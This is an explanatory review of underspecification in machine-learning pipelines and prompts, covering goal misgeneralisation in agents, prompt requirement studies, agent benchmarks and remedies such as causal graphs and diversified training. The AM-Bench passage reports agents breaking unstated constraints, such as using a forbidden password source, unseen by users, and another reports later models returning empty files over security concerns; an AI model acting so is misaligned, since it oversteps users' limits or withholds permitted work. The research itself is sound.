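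Researchers also use the word "underspecification" in conflicting ways. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) link under-specification to misspecified goals and attribute goal misgeneralisation to limited training data. They use the term for cases where people left something out when stating the goal, whereas Shah and colleagues use it for cases where the training data fit more than one goal. The first is the incomplete specification described earlier, and the second is the underspecified pipeline.

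### F* as a list of missing requirements

Requirements engineers tend to connect the two. Heyn and colleagues attribute underspecification to the difficulty of translating high-level requirements into data requirements. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi, Kästner and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification in prompts as the omission of essential requirements, and describes it as a known problem in both ordinary software and trained models.

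Neither group writes in terms of F*, but the idea translates easily. Adding a requirement R to what the pipeline checks keeps only the models that satisfy it:

F*_R = { f in F* : f satisfies R }

On this reading, F* contains models that behave differently in important ways because nobody gave the pipeline the requirements that would have excluded some of them. The explanations above also differ in how much of F* survives.

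| Models in F* that satisfy R | Explanation | Effect of adding R |
|---|---|---|
| All | Leaving R out was harmless. | None, as long as F* stays the same |
| Some | The pipeline left R undetermined. | The team can reject the others without lowering its held-out score. |
| None | The data or the score favour the wrong behaviour. | The team must accept a lower score or change what it measures. |

Most omissions are probably harmless. For example, a fall detector that never receives the date doesn't need a requirement to give the same answer on Tuesdays and Wednesdays. But a new sensor or type of model changes F*, so a requirement that every model previously met may then need checking.

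Small omissions also add up. Suppose there are ten unstated requirements, and each training run has a 90% chance of satisfying each one. If the chances are independent, a run satisfies all ten only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time.

CoinRun shows why Heyn and colleagues' version of the argument is better than the simpler claim that nobody stated the requirement. The developers had stated that the agent should reach the coin, and the reward expressed this correctly. But they had no data requirement that the coin appear in different places. Interviewing them about what the agent should do would only have produced the goal they had already stated.

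Some requirements are easy to state but hard for a pipeline to meet. *Machine Learning with Requirements* describes models that estimate a person's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The risk over ten years cannot be lower than the risk over five, but neural networks broke this rule at least once for more than 99% of patients. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, broke it for about 20%. Each period had its own separately trained model, so nothing connected the predictions. A team that kept retraining the networks until the rule held for everyone might never finish. It would do better to switch to a type of model whose predicted risk cannot fall as the period gets longer.

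A team also can't easily tell whether it has listed enough requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose holding out some requirements, as developers hold out examples. Each requirement has its own data, loss and acceptable threshold. If a model trained on some requirements also satisfies held-out ones, it has probably learned more of what people wanted than the training requirements expressed.

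However, their guarantee is hard to obtain. They score each violation on a scale from 0 to 1 by squaring the amount by which the model misses the threshold. Their simplest method needs about 3,500 randomly drawn requirements, more than most teams write, to estimate within 0.1, with 95% confidence, how much worse the average score is on new requirements. The estimate also covers only the kinds of requirement that somebody thought to include, and the researchers say choosing requirements that capture people's intentions remains an open problem.

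### What retraining can show

Clear differences between retrained models that score equally well are conclusive evidence of underspecification. Structural explanations cannot account for these differences, because the data and the score were the same each time.

Underspecification explains only part of the failure. On pixelated photographs, the copies of ResNet-50 described earlier lost about 56 percentage points of accuracy on average, far more than the gap between the best and worst copies. Most of the loss was therefore common to all the copies and needs another explanation.

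If the retrained models all fail in the same way, the test is inconclusive. The cause may be structural, or the optimiser may reach the same shortcut every time from a set that also contains good models. For example, suppose the developers of the simple detector with weights for impact and stillness record impact in smaller units, so that a fall in the senior homes measures 10 instead of 1. F* contains the same detectors as before, with the impact weight divided by 10. But the loss is now ten times as steep for impact as for stillness. Training from weights of zero therefore ends at about (0.099, 0.0099), and the resulting detector relies almost entirely on impact.

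A fall on carpet now has an impact of 3 and a stillness of 0.9, and the detector outputs about 0.31, well below the alarm threshold of 0.5. Training from any starting weights between 0 and 0.3 also produces a detector that misses this fall. A team could try a thousand such seeds and see the same failure each time, although F* still contains detectors that would have caught the fall.

Something similar probably happened in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues consider the task underspecified, although they report that the agents' behaviour was consistent across random seeds. The stricter definition requires that the pipeline can return models that differ, and their seeds did not show that it can. Their claim makes sense if it refers to F*, since an agent that went for the coin would have earned the same rewards in training.

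Testing only a few seeds can also miss real variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and found that changing only the seed could change the preference. They also found occasional outliers. If one run in 100 behaves differently, ten runs will all agree about 90% of the time, and a team needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an exception.

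Training history, as well as chance, affects what an agent learns to pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, some of them in two stages with different targets. They then let each agent choose between pairs of objects, many of them new to it. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had found, and features of the first target often still attracted agents after the second stage. A model with 57 fitted numbers predicted the choices from the training history much better than guessing, even for training pipelines left out of the fitting. But Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so they could not measure how much its preferences would have changed if they had repeated the training.

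When every run fails in the same way, a team can learn more by building a model that meets the requirement and testing it on the original held-out data. Shah and colleagues found that more varied training levels prevented the failure in CoinRun. If an agent trained that way also does as well as the old agents on the original levels, F* already contained a good model. For the skin lesions, the team could cover the ink, train a model on the skin alone and see how far its score falls. A large drop would suggest a structural failure, though it could also mean that the team had not found the best way to classify lesions from the skin alone.

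## What happens when requirements are given to a language model as a prompt?

A team that builds on a language model can add a missing requirement by writing a sentence in the prompt, the instructions given to the model, without altering or collecting data. Developers may seem to be writing specifications again, since prompts are in ordinary language, but a language model also fills gaps in its instructions with defaults learned in training, whereas conventional code contains only the behaviour that somebody programmed.

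Suppose the makers of the watch ask a language model for "a short message to the ambulance crew with the wearer's address". They haven't decided whether the message should list the wearer's medicines. A programmer who wrote a template by hand would have to include the medicines or leave them out, and anyone could check the template later. With a language model, the makers have to test many messages to find out whether it usually lists the medicines, and the next version of the model may behave differently.

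### A trip adviser and a missing visa

Yang and colleagues studied this problem in 2025, and their main example is a trip adviser prompt they found online. The prompt specifies personalised itineraries and a friendly, culturally sensitive tone, rules out bookings, and requires the model to clarify ambiguous preferences. When a user requests a seven-day trip to China in July, the model replies enthusiastically with a route from Beijing through Xi'an to Shanghai. The prompt contains nothing about visas or summer weather, so an answer could follow every instruction and the user could still be refused entry for lack of a visa.

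The researchers also count follow-up questions among the omissions. This is debatable, because the prompt tells the model to ask users about their interests, diet and preferred activities. However, it doesn't specify whether the model should ask before or after proposing an itinerary, so the requirement is only partly stated.

A requirement to remind travelers about visas is easy to forget because it matters only for some trips. Only three of the 21 requirements that Yang and colleagues took from existing prompts were conditional in this way, compared with 21 of the 39 they found by other means. Developers who try a few requests and correct what looks wrong will probably miss a requirement that none of those requests triggers.

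### Sixty requirements, stated and unstated

Yang and colleagues collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions. Some requirements came from existing prompts, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, proposed the rest. The researchers kept the ones that at least one of three people considered important. Each prompt stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements, rotated so that every requirement appeared in half the prompts. Scripts and language models checked the outputs, and in a sample the language models agreed with people 95.6% of the time.

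Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which outputs satisfied it by 22.6% on average, and by as much as 93.1%. Yet in 41.1% of cases, the models satisfied an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They reached that rate for 70.7% of format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but for only 22.9% of conditional ones. They also reached it for 65.2% of the requirements from existing prompts, which suggests that developers often specify what a model would do anyway.

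The results for conditional requirements are probably too favourable, because the checkers counted a requirement as satisfied whenever it didn't apply. If 20 trips in 100 need a visa, an adviser that never mentions visas scores 80%, and one that fails to mention them for half of the trips that need one scores 90%. The checkers are also not accurate enough to apply the 98% threshold reliably, since their judgments differed from people's in more than 4% of cases. The figure of 41.1% is therefore a rough estimate.

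Stating every requirement in the prompt didn't solve the problem, because the models followed requirements less reliably when given many at once. When a prompt stated a single requirement, the models satisfied it 98.7% of the time. With 19 requirements in one prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3, a smaller open model. Even at 85%, an output would satisfy all 19 only about 5% of the time if each were met independently. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but many of those satisfied less often had no obvious conflict.

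Yang and colleagues then used software to search for better prompts, scoring each candidate on all 20 requirements, whether or not the prompt stated them. One method rewrote the prompt, and another chose which requirements to state. Together they improved satisfaction by 4.8% on average, and the second also shortened the prompts by more than 40%. For the trip adviser, satisfaction rose only from 80.3% to about 81%.

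These models are now old, and newer evidence favours stating more, at least on programming tasks. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), specifications that listed constraints, edge cases and forbidden behaviour reduced failures on hidden tests by 47.2%, compared with 8.7% for prompts with only some light structure added. But when a requirement changed, 16.7% of the programs built from the detailed specifications lost some behaviour that had worked before, compared with 8.3% of those built from lightly structured prompts, although each affected program in the first group lost less.

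### When the model changes under the prompt

A prompt that works today depends partly on model defaults that its developer did not choose. Yang and colleagues compared three successive versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3. After an update, satisfaction of a requirement fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases where the prompt left it out, almost twice as often as when the prompt stated it. Between May and August 2024, for example, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce product descriptions that readers could skim, and a developer who had not written down that requirement would have had no test for it.

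The evidence on newer models is thinner. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual comparison of Anthropic's Claude models. When a prompt was missing data, Claude Haiku 3.5 still produced the requested file, while three later models returned an empty one because of security concerns. Either behavior might suit a particular application, but software that relied on one could break with a model that does the other.

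Developers can't always postpone an update, because providers retire old models. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source applications replaced retired models. Most of the applications used only prompts, without tools or extra training, and the typical replacement in this group changed six lines of code. That suggests many teams swap the model's name and keep the prompt, although some may have run tests that don't appear in the code.

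### From an ambiguous sentence to running code

Human programmers also receive incomplete specifications, but they can notice a gap and ask. *The Specification Paradox* (Sirqueira and Faciroli, 2026) argues that AI instead "transforms ambiguity into executable behavior". If a model misreads a requirement and then writes the code, the tests and the documentation, all three can share the mistake, so the tests pass. The article concludes that good specifications become more important as code generation improves. It reports no experiment, but other researchers have tested parts of its argument.

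Models sometimes ask users about missing requirements. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The tendency to build without asking therefore differs between models, and developers may be able to train it away.

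When a model doesn't output a clarifying question, running it again may not reveal the ambiguity either. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote a function that returned the largest number of any kind. The task's author had wanted the largest whole number, which the instruction also allowed.

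Richter and Papadakis sample programs until two behave differently or they reach a limit. If 59 programs in a row behave alike, they can be 95% confident that at most 5% of further programs would differ. But this shows only that the model is consistent, and consistent programs can all be wrong, just as ten retrained fall detectors can all miss the same fall. On more than 10% of tasks in MBPP, a standard set of short programming tasks, models produced programs that all behaved in the same wrong way. On deliberately underspecified versions of the tasks, the rate could exceed 50%. Some of these failures may be ordinary programming errors, especially on harder tasks, where a model can misinterpret a clear problem in the same way every time.

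### Requirements that arrive one at a time

People often discover what they want during a conversation, which is why requirements engineers hold several interviews before anyone builds the product. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models perform when requirements emerge gradually in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn.

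A user might write in one instruction that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that two melt every 15 minutes, and that he needs 60. Jay gains a net 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. If the user instead gives these facts over several messages and mentions the melting last, a model may already have answered "three hours" and must then abandon that answer.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Rewording explained little of this drop, because giving the same pieces in a single message lowered performance by only about 5%. Over ten runs of each conversation, the 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. Models tended to offer complete answers too early, assume the missing details, and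 then rely on those answers. Even when a final message repeated every piece, GPT-4o scored 76.6%, compared with 93.0% for the complete instruction.

Results for newer models conflict. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) found that revealing details over three turns lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy only from 99% to 96% on school mathematics, but from 65% to 46% on search tasks. Accuracy in mathematics fell to 80.5% when the user also revised details and switched tasks. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the split instructions from Laban and colleagues. In that experiment, GPT-5.2 fell from 94.5% to 69.6% in mathematics, and from 92.7% to 48.5% on average over four kinds of task. The two experiments simulate users differently, so GPT-5.5's smaller loss isn't clear evidence of progress.

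### What an agent may do

An incomplete prompt matters more when the model can act. An agent that books travel can buy the wrong ticket, not just recommend it. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of incomplete prompts on five models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4. They took 48 tasks with complete instructions and made the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or absent. Over 20,160 runs, they scored separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it followed the original constraints.

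Unclear or missing goals reduced completion by 57.2 percentage points, so users would usually notice that something was wrong. Unclear or missing constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points but reduced compliance by 73.0 points. In one task, an agent must set a directory's access permissions, and it violates a constraint if it uses a forbidden password source, even if the permissions end up correct. The user gets the finished work and may never learn how the agent produced it.

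The size of that fall depends on the experiment's design. Huang and colleagues deliberately provided tools that could break the rules, and judged agents by rules that some prompts had omitted. The result shows how little the agents' defaults protected a constraint that the user hadn't made clear, not that agents disobey. The researchers also estimated that answering the agents' questions would have let them complete much of their unfinished work but prevented few violations. An agent has little reason to ask about a rule if nothing suggests that the rule exists.

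In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) propose that teams decide such matters before writing prompts. Teams would first record why the task needs an agent, including a measurable advantage over simpler software. For an agent that coordinates hospital discharges, the target is at least a 20% improvement across 90 patient episodes. A code-review agent fails this test because its steps are predictable and a single prompted model would be enough.

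If the agent is justified, the team writes a delegation policy that sorts its possible actions into three tiers.

| Tier | Hospital discharge agent |
|---|---|
| May do alone | Read the patient's chart and compare medication lists |
| May propose for approval | Draft discharge instructions for a clinician |
| May never do | Sign discharge orders, send instructions to the patient or change standing medication orders |

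The policy also covers what the agent may remember, when it must stop and what the team must retest after a model upgrade. In the example, the agent stops if chart data are still missing after two hours. These are ordinary requirements, and Arora and colleagues object that teams currently bury them in prompts and software settings.

Arora and colleagues say that agents should not be used for high-stakes actions, yet their proposal uses one in discharging patients, which is plainly high-stakes. Presumably the agent qualifies because clinicians still make the dangerous decisions, but then its safety depends on how carefully they read its drafts. The researchers developed the scheme with two experienced practitioners and have not yet tested it on a working system.

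Limits on authority also don't determine whether an agent is useful. *4D-ARE* (Yu and Zhao, 2026) describes an agent that Yu and Zhao built for bank managers. When a manager asked why one region had met only 80% of its target, the agent replied with more figures, such as the number of customer visits per week. Nobody had specified which causes it should consider. The paper proposes listing these in advance, from staff actions through resources to market conditions, but has only preliminary evidence from one pilot. Such work is still uncommon. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers and found that, of five development stages, requirements received the smallest share of contributions.

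### Gaps in the published rules

When a prompt leaves something open, the model's response depends on defaults that its developer has tried to shape. Some developers publish rules for this purpose, often called a model specification or constitution, and use them in training. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations that such rules do not settle.

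Researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that each set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from four companies answered, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so this number doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter a gap in the requirements.

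Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules, using three models as judges. All five broke the rules in 0.7% of cases where they gave similar answers and in 9.7% of cases where they disagreed most. The researchers read examples and found contradictions in the rules. Under one rule, the models must assume that users have good intentions, while others restrict dangerous information, so any answer to a request with both legitimate and harmful uses can be a violation. But a failure by all five models doesn't prove that the rules are at fault, since models from one company may share a weakness.

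The rules left other cases open. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to make weapons for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to build a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused, but the judges found that every answer complied. The rules therefore excluded the worst behaviour without determining how helpful a refusal should be.

The judges also read the same rules differently. When a home-school science curriculum left out evolution and climate change, one judge accepted it because everything in it was true, while another considered the omissions a breach of factual accuracy. Across 5,000 answers, the judges' agreement had a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People might disagree about such cases too, so adding a rule won't necessarily settle them.

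### Can better models infer the rest?

These gaps may matter less as models improve, because a capable assistant, like an experienced colleague, can infer what people usually mean. The study by Yang and colleagues offers some support for this: o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, satisfied unstated requirements about a fifth more often than Llama 3.3. A less specific prompt can even help. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) lists 54 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a failing program from the original task description and a correct one from a less specific version.

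Training also helps when the user supplies details gradually during a conversation. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained small open models on such conversations and recovered 75% to 100% of the lost performance. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training cannot solve this problem, because the user has left information out. But in their own test, the user eventually supplies every detail, so the model has the information and fails to use it properly.

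Liu and colleagues' argument is much stronger when the user never supplies the detail. Suppose 70% of the people who send a certain prompt want one thing and 30% want another. If a model has only the prompt and must give one answer, it can satisfy at most 70% of them. More generally,

best possible success rate = E[ maxᵢ P(i | prompt) ]

where i is what the user wants and E is the average over prompts. A better model can approach this limit but cannot exceed it without more information, such as the user's files, past conversations or an answer to a question.

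Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested the effect of removing such details by deleting two pieces of information from tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could otherwise complete. Its success rate, counting the best of three attempts, fell from 100% to 38.7%. When it could question a simulated user who knew the missing details, the rate rose to 80.6%. The researchers favoured details that were important and hard to guess, so the fall is weak evidence about the effect of typical omissions, but the recovery shows that missing information caused more of the failures than lack of ability did. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) likewise found that the loss from underspecified prompts "can hardly be reduced without user knowledge".

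So the reply is convincing for requirements that most people share. A better trip adviser will probably remember visas, and a better bank agent should recognise that someone who asks "why" wants to know the causes. The reply is weak for local facts and private preferences. A language model may well infer that the ambulance crew needs the address first, but if the local service rejects messages longer than 160 characters, the watch's makers have to find that out from the service and put it in the prompt.

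## What can be done about missing requirements and underspecified pipelines?

Most remedies for missing requirements and underspecified pipelines remove only the ambiguity that somebody thought to look for. The makers of the watch, for example, will ask the ambulance service about message length only if it occurs to them that there might be a limit. A few remedies can also reveal problems that nobody suspected, but each covers only some of the places where a problem could be.

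### Working through a checklist

A checklist can remind a team of topics it has overlooked. Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, present PerSpecML, a list of 59 concerns divided among five perspectives: system objectives, user experience, infrastructure, model and data. A requirements engineer works through the perspectives in order. For each concern, the engineer and the relevant colleagues decide whether it applies, write down what the system needs, and mark it as desirable, important or essential. One concern, "forcefulness", is how strongly the system pushes the user to do what the model indicates. This would prompt the team to decide whether the watch should call an ambulance automatically or only suggest a call.

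The researchers tested the list in three rounds and revised it after each one. First, 68 people on two courses used an early version to specify a system that predicts whether a bank's customers will repay a loan. Next, six practitioners reviewed specifications that the researchers had written, with help from the product owners, for two finished projects at an oil company. One remarked that forcefulness came up early with the list, whereas the project had dealt with it only during validation. Finally, 14 practitioners at a Brazilian e-commerce company used the list to specify two new systems, and 13 of them strongly agreed that it was useful.

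These ratings show that people liked the list, but not that it uncovers more requirements than an ordinary meeting would, because no team worked without it for comparison. In the first of the three rounds, only six of the 68 participants thought anything was missing, yet practitioners in the last round asked to add three concerns: running costs, software library versions, and the decline in a model's performance over time. So a team's impression that its list is complete is weak evidence that it is. A list meant for all kinds of system is also bound to be general. It can remind the watch's makers to check the quality of their data, but they still have to think of carpets themselves.

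### From engineers' knowledge to a causal graph

Causal modelling leads to more specific questions. Heyn and colleagues propose a procedure with four steps, which they tried on the Siemens detector for cooling faults in electric motors. The first step is to collect causes and effects that the engineers already know, and the second is to draw them as arrows:

vibration ← mechanical fault → reduced airflow → cooling fault → higher temperature

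In this graph, a mechanical fault can cause both vibration and a cooling fault, so the two tend to occur together although neither causes the other. In the third step, the team looks for such misleading connections and works out what would block them. This led to the earlier requirement not to classify a cooling fault from vibration alone. A cooling fault also changes the motor's magnetic field, so the model needs magnetic field measurements as well as temperature. In the fourth step, the team checks that no variable is indirectly its own cause, and that sensors can measure everything needed to block the misleading connections. This includes the surrounding temperature, which is why the extra sensor mentioned earlier is needed.

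A causal graph also implies that some variables are unrelated. No arrows connect the surrounding temperature to vibration, so the two should be independent. Software can track their correlation while the motors run, without any labels, and raise an alarm if it passes a threshold. A correlation might mean that mechanical faults are more common in hot weather, which the engineers had not allowed for. Some of the graph's other predictions apply only among motors that all have a cooling fault, or all lack one. A team can check those in a laboratory, but not easily in use, when it doesn't know which motors have the fault.

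Some checks derived from the graph cannot fail. For example, the graph implies that, for given readings of temperature, magnetic field and vibration, the detector's output does not depend on the surrounding temperature. A model that receives only those three readings satisfies this automatically. Heyn and colleagues suggest causing faults at different surrounding temperatures and seeing whether the detection rate changes. This test is stricter because the surroundings also affect the temperature reading.

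The method is a proposal with one worked example, and its effect on a detector has not been measured. Heyn and colleagues also leave open how a team would know that its graph contains enough, which matters because a monitor can't reveal a connection with anything missing from the graph.

### Rules that a model cannot break

*Machine Learning with Requirements* proposes that teams use their written rules throughout development. Labelling software can offer only the label combinations that the rules allow, training can penalise violations, and testers can check each rule before release. The models tested on the driving dataset ROAD-R, for example, broke one or more of its 243 rules in at least 89% of their predictions.

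The strongest option is to build the rule into the model. The diabetes predictors described earlier could give a patient a lower risk over ten years than over five, because each period had its own model. Suppose a single model instead estimates h_t, the probability that someone who is still healthy develops diabetes in year t. The risk over t years is then

R_t = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_t)

Every factor is between 0 and 1, so the risk can never fall as the period gets longer, whatever weights training produces.

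For logical rules about labels, developers can add a final layer that corrects the model's outputs. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) describes one such layer, CCN+. Developers put the labels in a fixed order, and the layer adjusts each one to fit the labels before it. Suppose a traffic light can't be both red and green, but a model gives it a score of 0.8 for red and 0.6 for green, with a threshold of 0.5. If red comes first in the order, the layer lowers the score for green. If green comes first, it lowers the score for red. The output obeys the rule in both cases, but the car stops in one and drives on in the other, so obeying the rule doesn't guarantee that the output is correct.

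Experiments have given mixed results on whether such rules reduce accuracy. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) reports that guaranteeing the rules improved predictions when training data were scarce, although stricter versions could slightly reduce accuracy. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025), training on the rules made models satisfy them more often but predict less well. The results may differ because a rule adds information that a small dataset lacks but a large one may already contain. Labelling errors can also lower measured accuracy. ROAD-R labels some vehicles as both incoming and outgoing, so a model that correctly follows the rule against this receives a lower score.

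All these methods start from a rule that somebody has stated, so they can only close a known gap. *Machine Learning with Requirements* also mentions software that discovers rules in the data. But such software might learn from the senior homes' data that every fall involves a hard impact, and the developers would then build the gap into the detector.

### Searching for failures

Teams can also look for missing requirements by trying to make a system fail. *From Failure to Alignment* presents REAL, a framework for doing this, and tests it on an automatic braking system in a driving simulator. The team first writes a grammar, which lists the types of pedestrian, surroundings and behaviour a scene can contain. A search program combines these into scenes and favours the ones that lead to collisions, late braking or unnecessary braking. The team discards failures in unrealistic scenes and groups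 the rest by probable cause. It then decides whether to change the data, the model, the rest of the system or the requirement itself.

The braking system combined YOLOv5s, a small detector trained on ordinary photographs, with a conventional controller. Besides the failures with children and in fog described earlier, the car had trouble with nearby pedestrians and braked late for at least one who wore bright clothing. The researchers tried five repairs.

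| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Use a larger detector | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked late at short distances. |
| Fine-tune on 1,000 examples of child pedestrians | In scenes that had failed, collisions fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather, and successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100%. |
| Retrain on 50 examples of failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures continued. |
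| Brake gently from 30% confidence and fully above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs). |
| Rewrite the requirements | The team stated limits for visibility, response time and confidence. |

In the paper's results, fine-tuning alone eliminated the collisions with children in normal weather and restored braking in fog. This seems to contradict the paper's conclusion that the system needed coordinated changes at several levels, though the paper also mentions remaining failures linked to clothing. Some of the improvement may have come from the detector adapting to the simulator's graphics rather than learning about children, because the new examples came from the same simulator as the tests.

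The paper also attributes the larger detector's late braking to its slower processing, which took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels only about two centimetres in the extra time, so there was probably another cause. With only 25 runs, two collisions are compatible with a true collision rate anywhere from about 1% to 26%. Braking at 30% confidence probably also makes the car brake unnecessarily more often, as happened when the researchers adjusted the thresholds in an earlier version.

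A search like this can reveal a failure that nobody predicted, but only if the failure is a combination of things in the grammar. The grammar in this experiment could not produce a dog running into the road or a pedestrian falling over. For the watch, a search would probably expose the detector's weakness quickly if the grammar listed carpet among the floors, but it never would if the grammar listed only tiles and wood. The researchers say that teams should extend the grammar as they learn more, with help from the people affected. But none of those people took part in the experiment, and the researchers did not compare REAL with an ordinary requirements process.

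Rewriting the requirements is the easiest fix to abuse. If the team declares fog outside the system's limits, failures in fog no longer count, but the car may still hit a child if someone drives it in fog.

### Choosing a model by stress test

A team that has discovered a failure can turn it into a stress test and accept only models that pass. If the pipeline is underspecified, passing may not require new training data, because models with equally good held-out scores can get different stress-test scores, as *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* showed. For example, the makers of a fall-detecting watch could train 50 detectors, keep those with good held-out scores and choose the one that catches the most falls on carpet.

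The benefit depends on how much the models differ. The best of 50 models is typically about 2.25 standard deviations above the average. Choosing the best of the ResNet-50 copies described earlier would raise accuracy on pixelated photographs from 19.7% to about 25%, still far below the copies' average on ordinary photographs. It would raise accuracy on brightened photographs by less than one percentage point.

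Selection can also overfit the stress test. Suppose the 50 detectors catch 80% of falls on carpet on average, and their true recall varies with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the test contains 100 such falls, chance adds a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, provided that the detectors' chance errors are independent. The best detector will score about 2.25 × 5 ≈ 11 points above average, or 91%, but only part of this advantage is real:

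real advantage ≈ measured advantage × real variance / measured variance ≈ 11 × 9/25 ≈ 4 points

The detector's true recall is therefore about 84%. If the requirement is 85%, the team will accept the detector and believe it passed easily, though it probably fails.

The team can avoid this by choosing the detector with one set of recordings and deciding whether to accept it with another. The second set becomes less reliable every time the team fails, changes something and tries again, so it needs replacing occasionally. New recordings from the same carpet also won't show whether the detector works on a different carpet. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) reported the best of many models in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, so they used a second dataset to check that the high scores were not just a result of overfitting to the test.

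### Training models to disagree

Retraining a model and selecting among the copies doesn't help if every copy has the same flaw. Teney and colleagues showed this using images made of four small pictures, one of them a handwritten digit. In the training data, any of the four was enough to predict the label. They trained 32 ordinary networks in each of five runs. Every network relied on the digit alone and did no better than chance when only one of the other pictures could be used to predict the label.

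Their remedy is to train several models at once and penalise them for being similar. The penalty compares the models' gradients, which measure how strongly each output responds to each part of the input. For the simple fall detector, which adds w₁ × impact to w₂ × stillness, the gradient is just the pair of weights. Suppose a second detector has the weights v₁ and v₂. The two gradients have nothing in common when

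w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ = 0

Both detectors must also fit the recordings from the senior homes, so each pair of weights has to add up to 1. If no weight is negative, the only solution is (1, 0) for one detector and (0, 1) for the other, so one relies entirely on impact and the other entirely on stillness.

The developers can train this pair without having thought about carpet. They then run both on unlabelled recordings from buyers' homes. A fall on carpet with an impact of 0.3 and a stillness of 0.9 sets off only the second detector, so the developers know which wearer to call. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) suggests that the number of distinct models a team can train this way indicates how underspecified the task is. The team needs some other source of information to choose between the models.

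*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) combines both stages in a method called DivDis. A single network has two or more "heads", each of which gives its own answer. All the heads learn to predict the training labels, while training also pushes their answers towards statistical independence on unlabelled data from deployment. The method does not push for complete disagreement, because a head that always gives the opposite answer relies on the same clue. A person then labels a few of the examples on which the heads disagree most, and the team keeps the head that gets the most right.

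In one experiment, every water bird in the training photographs was in front of water and every land bird in front of land. The researchers scored each method by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. DivDis scored 82.4% with two heads and 16 extra labels, while two ordinary networks combined scored 34.8%. Using extra labels to choose between the ordinary networks raised their score only to 36.0%, so the improvement came from training the heads to differ and not from the labels alone. On the tumour images in Camelyon17, DivDis was 90.4% accurate at the new hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images. DivDis did worse on photographs of faces, scoring 55.0% on the hardest group. Another method reached 81.1% there when researchers tuned it with information about the groups.

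The method also depends on the unlabelled data and the network. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested DivDis and a similar method with different unlabelled data and different networks. Using the second-best type of network or pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the misleading clue matched the right answer too often or too rarely in the unlabelled data. If the clue matches every time, disagreement can't separate the two. For the watch, unlabelled recordings wouldn't help with carpet if they all came from homes with hard floors.

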